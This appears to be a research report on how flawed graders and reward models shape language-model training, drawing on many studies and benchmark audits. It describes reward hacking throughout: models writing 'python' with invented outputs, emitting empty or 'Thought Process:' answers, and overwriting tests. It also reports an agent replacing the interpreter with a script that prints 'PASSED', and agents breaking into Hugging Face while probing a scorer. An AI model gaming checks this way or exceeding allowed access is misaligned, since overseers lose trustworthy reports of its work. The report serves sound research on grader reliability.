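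A grader's errors tend to be systematic, meaning that they depend on some feature of the attempt and recur whenever that feature does. Ray (2026) argues in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* that each bug in a grader accepts a recognisable kind of wrong answer, whereas a tired labeller makes random errors. A bug becomes exploitable if the policy produces that kind of answer often enough for training to reinforce it. Ray built a deliberately faulty maths grader that took the first number in a response as its answer. A simple search that kept the highest-scoring response templates and altered them reached an average reward of 0.97, while a stricter grader accepted only about 15% of the answers. The search found the bug from the scores alone, without a language model, though the tasks were small and artificial.

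### Reward models trained on perfect labels

Reward models offer a direct test of whether good labels are enough, because developers train them on labels and then optimise against them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran this test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using older models from the GPT-3 series. They used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. For each pair of responses, the one the gold model scored higher was labelled as better, so every label was correct by the experiment's standard. The researchers then trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

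They then optimised responses against a smaller model. The gold model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. This happened with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n generated responses.

The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. These formulas fitted the gold score well, with a and b as constants that depend on the reward model:

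best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a ÷ 2b and then falls. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

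More labels also help less than one might hope. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the logarithm of the number of comparisons and the allowed KL divergence. They therefore recommend increasing the allowed divergence only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their model, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the best achievable improvement by only about 40%. The proof assumes that the true quality of responses is normally distributed and independent across responses, and that nobody knows in advance which comparisons will be useful. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted the formula closely.

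### When can nobody hack a grader?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when a grader can be simpler than the real goal and still be safe to optimise. It calls a pair of reward functions hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy (the reward used in training) while lowering the true reward.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot always cleans the same set of rooms. It leaves out the kitchen, but it never gives a higher score to a set of rooms that is worth less.

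That changes if the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that cleans only the attic with one that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic half the time. The second robot earns more true reward (1.5 versus 1) but less proxy reward (0.5 versus 1). Language models also choose their outputs partly at random, so they are more like this case.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the set of policies includes all the random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives all policies the same score. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, policies that depend only on the current state, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It still holds when the set is limited to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly free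 of randomness. However, for any finite set of policies with at least two that behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks some policies differently from the true reward and doesn't give them all the same score.

A single error is enough to make a pass-or-fail grader reward a worse policy more than a better one. Suppose the maths grader's only mistake is to accept the number list. One policy lists numbers 60% of the time, another answers correctly 50% of the time, and both fail otherwise. The first policy gets more reward, although it never does the task. The same argument works if the grader's only mistake is to reject one correct answer.

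So by this definition nearly every real grader is hackable, and good and terrible graders get the same label. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition for being unhackable clearly too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues describe their own definition as arguably too strict. It counts a tiny difference in true reward as much as a disaster, and it includes pairs of policies that training would never reach. They also stress that a hackable reward may still never lead to hacking. But the theorem does rule out a guarantee that holds however the policy changes, so safety has to come from limits on the policies or on the amount of optimisation.

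### Low average error and bad policies

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) studied whether a learned reward function that is accurate on its data will produce a good policy. They measure the result by regret, the amount of true reward the policy loses compared with the best possible one. For environments with finitely many states and actions, they show that a low enough average error guarantees low regret if the data cover every possibility. But for any fixed average error, however small, some data distributions allow a reward function with that error to lead to high regret. A penalty for leaving the starting policy doesn't remove the problem.

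A grader can pass a large spot check and still reward the wrong behaviour because errors on rare outputs barely change the average. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a learned grader's average error on the data is 0.001. If one kind of output makes up 1 in 10,000 items, the grader could be off by the maximum of 1 on all of them and add only 0.0001 to the average. To be sure that the error on this output is at most 0.1, a buyer would need an average error of 0.00001 or less. An even rarer output would require a lower average still, and one that never occurs in the data could get any score without affecting the average.

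Aouad and colleagues cite a related result by Zhu and colleagues, who assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people's choices between responses follow a standard statistical model. With more comparisons, the estimated reward approaches the true one, yet a policy trained on the estimate can still fail. A policy trained on a cautious estimate, which gives lower scores where data are scarce, succeeds if the data cover the relevant outputs well enough.

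### Software testing had the same problem

Engineers faced a version of this problem in software for aircraft and power stations. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that a program's reliability depends on its environment, so the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Failures in testing can predict failures in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs the program will receive. They wrote that no method existed for calculating a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

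They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running. Such faults are almost harmless when the inputs don't depend on them, as in an aircraft, where the weather doesn't change because the software misread it. But if a policy comes across such a fault in a grader and is rewarded for it, training makes the policy more likely to trigger the fault again.

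Even in a stable environment, testing can take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that should fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour missions. With ten copies running at once, testers would wait an average of about 114,000 years for the first failure. The calculation assumes a constant chance of failure per input, and the paper notes that the problem is even harder if that chance varies. It does vary during training, because the policy supplies the grader's inputs and each reward changes the policy.

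A grader doesn't need aircraft-level reliability, and a developer can test a text checker much faster than a flight computer. But it's harder to test a grader under the conditions in which it will be used, because the outputs that matter most come from the trained policy, which doesn't exist yet when the buyer checks the grader. Outputs from another strong model may resemble them more closely than the starting policy's outputs do, but that model hasn't been trained on this grader's mistaken rewards.

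### When the policy can change what the grader reads

So far the grader's input has been a piece of text. When the policy is an agent that works on a computer, the input can include anything the agent can change. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug may leave behind a folder of files. If the grader runs tests in that folder, the result depends on the test files, the settings and the installed software as well as the agent's program. If the agent can edit the tests, settings or software, it can change the result without fixing the bug.

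Researchers call it reward tampering when an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, for example by altering a sensor or the memory that stores the score. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. They note that a reward function could in principle penalise all tampering if its input recorded the effects, so there is no sharp line between tampering with a grader and exploiting a gap in it.

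The relevant part of the computer can be larger than the designer intended. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded in its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

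A spot check tests a grader only with its files as the sampled agents left them. An expert might read 300 submitted programs and agree with every grade, but if none of the agents edited a test file, the sample contains no evidence about what the grader would do with an edited one.

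## Which grader errors does training exploit, and which does it average out?

Reinforcement learning mostly averages out grader errors that occur at random. But if the grader wrongly accepts attempts because they have some feature, training can exploit the error by teaching the policy to produce that feature. The harm depends on whether producing the feature interferes with the real task, and probably also on how many questions the trick works on.

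### Random errors and the sign of J

A random error has nothing to do with what the attempt contains. For example, a faulty grader might reverse one verdict in five, whatever the attempt looks like. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied how much of this training can tolerate. They describe a grader by a single number:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of correct attempts that the grader accepts. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts attempts at random. It is negative if the grader accepts wrong attempts more often than correct ones.

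They then work out how p, the probability that an attempt at a question is wrong, changes under an algorithm like DeepSeek's. For very small training steps and no KL penalty, the result is

rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. J ÷ σ is the difference in average advantage between correct and wrong attempts. Suppose a policy is right 25% of the time, and the grader accepts 90% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.6. Correct attempts then get an average advantage of about +0.90 and wrong ones about −0.30, a difference of 1.2. With a perfect grader the difference would be 2.3, so these errors roughly halve the training signal.

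The factor p² × (1 − p)² is largest when the policy is right half the time. It is tiny when nearly all attempts are wrong or nearly all are right, partly because a group must contain both right and wrong attempts for the comparison to be useful. Even with a perfect grader, a policy that is right 1% of the time starts learning about 127 times more slowly than one that is right half the time, and a policy that is never right doesn't learn at all.

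Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the policy improves or gets worse. If J is above 0, the policy makes fewer and fewer mistakes. If J is 0, there is no trend, and if J is below 0, mistakes come to dominate. In this model, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial errors in the grader. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

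Other experiments with random errors point the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, so that right answers scored 0 and wrong ones 1. That gives a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on the MATH-500 problem set, and it reached 75.85% without the flips. When Plesner and colleagues flipped all the scores in up to 15% of groups in a coding experiment, the best validation result stayed within 2 points of that from normal training.

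But a positive J doesn't guarantee a good result. According to the same survey, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, although J was 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping 10% of scores individually, instead of in whole groups, lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty and without the usual cap on updates, and random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Real training runs have a limited budget, so slower learning can leave the model worse at the end.

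The larger problem is that the equation uses one false positive rate for all wrong attempts. The maths grader from the previous section always accepts a list of every number from 0 to 999 and nearly always rejects other wrong answers. Before training, lists are so rare that J is almost 1. If training replaces the other wrong answers with lists, the false positive rate rises towards 1 and J falls towards 0, even though the grader hasn't changed. Rad and colleagues note that both rates may drift during training, in which case their equation gives only the direction at that moment.

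### Errors that the policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with systematic ones in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program (the oracle) can check every answer exactly. The training grader was the same program with one deliberate fault, such as accepting any response that contained a certain word.

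Each run had 500 steps, and each step used 64 new questions with four attempts at each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on separate test questions after training with different grader faults.

| Fault in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
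| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, Qwen was right 20.6% of the time and OLMo 16.2%. Both models were far less accurate after training, so the "python" fault did more than prevent learning.

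The two words had different effects because the models learned the habits that went with each. With "Certainly", the model opened with "Certainly!" and usually worked through the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote something like Python code and then made up the output. In one example it gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637. Nothing ran the code, but the grader accepted the response because of the word "python".

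With both "Certainly" and the 10% tolerance, accuracy improved for a while and then plateaued. By about step 50, the grader with the tolerance accepted almost every wrong answer. From then on, nearly all attempts scored 1, so there was little left to learn from, as with the median task at the start of this report.

False negatives were much less harmful because the models could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English, which at first meant almost all correct answers. Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector stop classifying its answers as English. Both then learned to do the maths, though later than usual. Egashira and colleagues point out that a model can't avoid false negatives this way if the grader rejects every answer to one kind of question, so it would learn nothing from those questions.

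The same patterns appeared with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The starting model made a difference, though. A Qwen model that had already been trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so that fault had no effect on it. But the model collapsed with most versions of the tolerance fault, possibly because it could already produce nearly correct answers and gained little by improving them.

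### Why some triggers are worse than others

To explain the difference between "Certainly" and "python", Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. It is the average advantage of the attempts that contain the trigger, calculated with the oracle's scores instead of the faulty grader's:

conditional advantage = sum of the oracle advantages of attempts with the trigger ÷ number of those attempts

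Suppose four of 16 attempts are correct. With oracle scores, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A phrase's conditional advantage is about +1.15 if it appears in three correct attempts and one wrong one, and −0.58 if it appears only in four wrong ones. When this value is positive, attempts with the phrase are better than average, so rewarding the phrase also rewards some good work.

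The researchers measured this for three-token phrases in 10,240 answers from the untrained model. They chose about 60 phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of answers, and trained a separate model with each one as the trigger. Four examples show the range of results:

| Phrase the grader accepts | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
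| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Models rewarded for "to the result" used it naturally, while adding numbers. The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, and the model learned to repeat the prompt repeatedly without giving an answer. "Let me verify" had about the same conditional advantage but was less than half as common at the start. It disappeared during training, probably because the model was also rewarded for correct answers, which mostly didn't contain it.

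A spot check of 300 answers from the untrained model would have caught all of these flaws, because about 15 or more would contain the phrase, and many of those would be wrong answers that the grader had accepted. The experiment is better evidence about which common flaws are dangerous than about flaws that turn up once in 10,000 attempts. However, Egashira and colleagues report that training can collapse when the false positive rate starts out very low.

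One experiment shows why counting a grader's errors isn't enough. The researchers took a grader that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one and made it accept near misses on one side only. The stricter grader made fewer errors on the untrained model's answers, but training with it produced worse models, especially with OLMo. The researchers suggest that errors on both sides partly balance out, while errors on one side push the model to overestimate or underestimate.

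The damage also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned the undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. A wrong answer with the word then earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always earned 1. So some randomness in a grader can weaken the incentive to exploit a flaw, although it also makes the rewards noisier.

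### Weak tests that did little harm

Egashira and colleagues planted the faults they studied, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied existing flaws in a grader that people use, the unit tests of the MBPP coding benchmark. MBPP has about three tests per task, and another project, MBPP+, has generated about 105 more for each. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using the original tests as the grader in one set of runs and only the extra tests in the other. The two sets were otherwise the same, with five random seeds each. Zhang registered the main comparison before collecting the results, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

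The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. But on 292 held-out tasks, always scored with the extra tests, models trained on the original tests scored 0.20 points lower. The 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set. The bound also stayed below 1.5 points in two other model families, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

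The comparison is good evidence against a collapse, but training didn't improve the models much with either grader. The Qwen models gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and about 1.6 or 1.7 on tasks from HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the overall gain. The experiment also can't show how the tests would perform in a longer run or with a larger model.

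Before training, Zhang had checked where the original tests were weak by running both sets of tests on 16 programs per task from the untrained model. Zhang defined a task's leakiness as the share of programs that failed the extra tests among those that passed the original ones. Leakiness predicted well on which tasks false positives would earn rewards during training, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean identical rankings of tasks). The correlations in the other two families were 0.81 and 0.70.

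On the 77 training tasks that the check had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Zhang calculated that repairing the tests for 18 tasks would remove about half of the false positives. But sixteen programs aren't enough to find every weak task, and training later exposed false positives on 74 tasks that had looked clean.

A correct program can fail an extra test. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs from the Qwen runs that were rewarded but failed the extra tests, and found real bugs in 47.57% of them. The other failures often came from faults in the extra tests, which sometimes rejected correct code or used inputs the task didn't allow. The estimate started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang refined the rules for what counted as a bug. The share was 45.37% for the DeepSeek model and 62.78% for Llama, whose programs received the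 least thorough review.

The grader rewarded many wrong programs. In 11.9% of the Qwen groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to wrong code. But the proportion of false positives among rewarded programs barely rose, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Zhang also ran the other two models for 800 steps and found no increase in either. The evidence is fairly strong for DeepSeek-Coder, but with Llama, Zhang would probably have missed an increase of four percentage points.

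According to Zhang, training kept mistakes the models were already making and didn't teach them new ones. Most of the typical wrong outputs already appeared in samples from the untrained models, among programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the task with the most persistent problem, all 55 buggy programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on one program that beat the tests. On held-out tasks with leaky tests, Qwen did 1.60 points worse after training on the original tests, but DeepSeek-Coder did 1.39 points better, so there is no consistent sign of harm on those tasks.

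### When the same wrong answer works on many questions

Part of the difference between "python" and the MBPP flaws may be that "python" worked on every question. A program that passes three weak tests for one task is usually no help on the next task.

It is easiest to start with a single question. Moya and colleagues show that, for very small training steps and a grader that never rejects correct work, the wrong share of accepted attempts grows exactly when

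L + q × D > 0

In this formula, q is the current share of accepted attempts that are wrong. D, which is never negative, measures how much the weight changes that favour wrongly accepted attempts differ from those that favour correct ones. L is positive if the weight changes that favour correct attempts over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted attempts over correct ones, and negative if they instead favour correct attempts over wrongly accepted ones.

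For a policy with three possible answers to one question (one correct, one wrongly accepted and one rejected) and a separate adjustable score for each, L is −1 and D is 2. The wrong share grows only if q is above one half, so whichever accepted answer starts out more common tends to take over. Rad and colleagues find a similar effect among several correct answers, where the one with the highest starting probability eventually takes over. By contrast, at the optimum described in the previous section, the ratio between accepted answers never changes.

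If training treated every question separately, number lists would disappear on questions that the policy usually answers honestly and dominate on questions where lists are more common than honest answers. But a language model uses the same weights for all questions, and Li and colleagues studied the effect of this sharing in their small multiplication model. They varied how many of the 64 questions had the same accepted wrong answer. The grader always accepted exactly one wrong answer per question, so its number of errors stayed the same.

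At the start, wrong answers that the grader accepted made up about 12.8% of rewarded answers. When each one worked on only one question, training cut this share to 2.5%, and the model's final accuracy was 97.4%. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64 questions, it made up an average of 16.0% of rewarded answers, ranging from 2% to 56% across ten runs, and accuracy was 84.0%. With training steps three times as large, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

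When the grader accepts a wrong answer on one question, the model gives that answer more often on other questions because they share the same weights, and when the grader rejects it, the model gives it less often. The effect is stronger for questions where the model gives that answer often. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the model, the number of questions sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference.

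This helps explain why repairing the flaw that worked everywhere left the model up to 38 percentage points more accurate than repairing the scattered flaws. With separate weights for each question, the gap was only 6 points. With shared weights, the average reward was at least 0.973 after either repair, so a developer who looked only at rewards would have thought both runs had succeeded.

Li and colleagues suggest this could explain why researchers disagree about the effects of grader errors. The flaws in Zhang's tests were specific to individual tasks, while other researchers studied editing a test file, which can work on any task. Li's group hasn't tested the idea on a full-sized language model, and it doesn't fully fit Zhang's results. Li's small model suppressed flaws that worked on only one question, but Zhang found that such flaws mostly persisted at the same level.

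### Does the grader rank attempts correctly?

If the error rate is a poor guide, a developer needs to measure something else before training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested how often a grader ranks the worse of two attempts higher. They used access rules, which are programs that allow or block an AI agent's action, because they could calculate the true quality of every attempt.

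Each decision depended on up to ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. The model had to explain a decision by naming the features that caused it. There were only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered. If a rule blocks uploads to outside domains, for example, the tool and the target domain explain the decision. An answer that names all ten features includes the right two, but only a fifth of it is relevant. The true score measures both completeness and relevance, so it gives this answer about 0.33 instead of 1.

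The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact score and with several flawed graders. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start. Two numbers in the last column are from separate runs.

| Grader | How often it prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks that the named features are enough, ignores extra ones | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |
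| Checks how many needed features appear, ignores extra ones | 13% | 0.69 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.71 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 4% | 0.82 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 31% | 0.64 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 3% | 0.84, 0.81 |

Training with graders that ignored extra features led the model to add more of them. In one run, the model went from naming about five features to between eight and nine. The grader that checked only the decision gave nearly every attempt full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect.

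Some graders gave inaccurate scores but did little harm because they still ranked explanations in roughly the right order. One grader was missing an access rule and often scored answers too low, but the models trained with it still reached 0.84 and 0.88. This makes sense because the training algorithm compares attempts within a group, so taking 0.2 off every score leaves the advantages unchanged. A language model used as a judge also ranked explanations fairly well, and the model trained with it reached 0.87 in a single run.

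They also found that it matters whether a grader tends to score too high or too low. Their formula for the loss in true score, compared with training on the exact score, is

loss ≈ β × s × u

where s is how often the grader prefers the worse explanation and u is the share of training steps in which attempts in a group get different scores. In the first set of experiments, β was 1.81 for graders that scored too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored too low. A grader that is too generous can reward an easy bad habit, while one that is too strict mostly wastes good attempts.

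The general pattern is more reliable than these numbers. When the researchers repeated the experiments with different software and a second model, the grader that ignored extra features caused a loss in all ten runs, and the loss exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. But the losses were between 0.02 and 0.10, down from about 0.22 originally, and the researchers couldn't explain why they were smaller. The values of β also fell, to 0.57 and 0.18. Generous graders still seemed to do more harm, but these figures aren't precise enough for a developer to predict how much.

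The approach also depends on having pairs of attempts whose true order is known, including examples of the trick the model might learn. Arunkumar and colleagues included padded explanations in their test set, so they could see that some graders rewarded padding. A developer who hadn't thought of padding could get a reassuring result from the same measurement.

### How much of the disagreement is real?

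Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and conclude that most of the apparent contradictions disappear once errors are separated by type. Studies concluding that imperfect graders are good enough mainly used random flips, while those that found plateaus or collapse mostly used false positives that the policy could trigger. They place Zhang's weak tests in a middle group of systematic errors that the policy doesn't manage to exploit.

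Wrong answer keys can belong to this middle group too. The survey cites Zhu and Kang, who replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. Scores fell by 1.5 points on average when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. Egashira and colleagues report that performance collapsed completely when Zhu and Kang used random answers as the key instead. With such a key, a correct attempt is hardly more likely to pass than a wrong one, so J is close to 0. The mathematical corrections other researchers developed for random errors didn't help, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates.

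Models also exploit flaws that nobody planted. In one experiment cited in the survey, a language model used as the grader too readily accepted answers that opened like reasoning. After training, 94.26% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the grader accepted. These cases fit Egashira and colleagues' account, since an empty answer is easy to produce, works on any question and can't also be correct.

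But most of this evidence comes from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. The models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several important results came from a single run or a single pair of policy and grader.

The reliance on Qwen matters because some Qwen models improve even when the rewards are meaningless. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The Qwen model may have seen the problems before, since it could complete 54.60% of them when given the first 60% of the text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.80%. A model that has memorised a benchmark could make almost any grader look good on it.

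There is even less evidence about agents. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that measured how grader errors affect the training of agents on long tasks, although companies already sell graders for this purpose. In the closest experiments they cite, models worked on programming problems and could overwrite the tests. Two of the eight models in one experiment learned to cheat without having seen examples of it. In another experiment, a small model called Phi-4-mini tried to cheat, failed, and went back to trying to solve the problems. A developer who checked the run then might have thought the grader was safe, but the model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

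## What do known answers and sampling inspection catch in a grader?

For a grader, the equivalent of a gold question is an attempt whose correct score the buyer already knows. A buyer can get such attempts in four ways:

- Run the reference solution, a correct solution that comes with the task. It must pass.
- Run an attempt that does nothing. It must fail.
- Run some wrong solutions. They must fail.
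- Have a second person solve the task blind, from the instruction alone. If the solution is correct, it must pass.

These checks are good at finding graders that reject correct work. They can also find graders that accept wrong work, but only if someone supplies the kind of wrong work those graders accept.

### Four checks on the median grader

The median grader has three test lists, all of odd length. A reference solution for the task could look like this:

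```
def median(numbers):
    s = sorted(numbers)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return s[n // 2]
    return (s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

Here is how the grader does on this program and four wrong ones:

| Attempt | Should | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | pass | pass |
| Return nothing | fail | fail |
| Return the middle element without sorting | fail | fail |
| Return the mean | fail | fail |
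| Sort and return one middle element | fail | pass |

The program that returns the mean passes on the first two lists, because their mean and median are equal, and fails only on the third. The last program shows that the tests lack an even-length list, but only because someone thought to try it. A task author who had thought of it would probably have included one in the tests.

A blind solve wouldn't find this gap either, because a competent programmer would handle even-length lists correctly and pass. It would find a different kind of fault. Suppose the tests also expected None for an empty list. The second programmer might reasonably raise an error instead, as Python's own median function does, and fail. The reference solution wouldn't reveal this fault if its author had also written the tests.

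### Running the reference solution more than once

Unlike a label, a grader can stop working when the software packages or websites it depends on change. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents. The benchmark's developers checked the tasks before release with human review, model-assisted audits and tests for exploits. Within months, the project had more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks.

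Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 tasks and released the repaired set as Terminal-Bench 2.1. In 16 of the 28, the tests didn't match the instruction. In one of these, the instruction was to speed up a database query, but the tests also required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instruction didn't mention. Twelve tasks had broken because something outside them had changed, eight had problems such as too little memory or time, and some had more than one fault.

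Rerunning the reference solution was the most dependable way to find tasks that had broken since release. When the researchers had cheaper models audit the tasks, the models agreed poorly on which had broken, with a kappa of 0.21 to 0.41. The reference run also helped set fair limits. Where a limit was too tight, the researchers generally raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests had used.

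They then compared 19 agents on the old and new versions. The ranking stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.958, but Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code rose three places. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower, probably because most of the repaired tasks were hard and they rarely solved them.

A must-pass run is especially useful when a language model has written the tasks. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 artificial websites with tasks for web agents. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible at first. The share rose to 94.8% after the researchers checked and repaired the websites, looking for at least one working sequence of steps for each task.

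The same run can expose a fault in a grader that uses a language model. In *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), Scale AI, which sells training data, studied its own graders for office work on a computer. A model gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5 because the software that prepared the memo for grading had extracted the text and tables but not the charts. After the researchers added a model that could read images, the score rose to 0.98. One run isn't enough for such a grader, though. Scale's own model-based grader scored three identical copies of another output at 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175.

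### Attempts that do nothing

Some graders fail even the simple test of scoring an empty attempt. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) cites an audit by Zhu and colleagues, which found that the τ-bench benchmark counted empty responses as successes on some tasks. Shi and colleagues report that a blank template or an unedited original file can score over 80% when a grader has weak checks. This can happen if most of the criteria cover things that were already true at the start, such as whether the file exists and opens.

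An agent can also change something else without touching the program it was supposed to fix. In Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a scripted agent replaced the Python interpreter with a script that printed "PASSED", and the benchmark's original grader gave it full marks. Testing the grader with an empty attempt wouldn't have exposed this, because an empty attempt leaves the interpreter alone. The repaired benchmark applies the agent's code changes to a fresh copy of the task's software and grades them there.

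### Correct solutions that the tests reject

OpenAI has audited coding benchmarks three times, and the first audit closely resembled a labelling project. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from the original SWE-bench. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled. Three developers then rated each task, and OpenAI used the most severe rating instead of the majority view. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 10% of good tasks, independently of the others, this rule would discard 27% of the good tasks. OpenAI accepted losing some good tasks to be more confident about the rest.

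The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for this or other reasons and chose 500 of the remaining ones for SWE-bench Verified. But the gold questions in this project tested the reviewers, not the graders. The reviewers had to rate whether the tests would reject correct work, but they could report tests that were easy to cheat only in a free-text field for other issues.

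The reviewers missed many faults even of the kind they were looking for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

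The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI selected, which a strong model often failed. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, which would be the minimum for the whole set if the reviewers were right. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified was invalid, and noted that the result depends on how strictly one judges a task. Both estimates relied heavily on tasks that models had failed, so they were less likely to include tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions, because models pass those.

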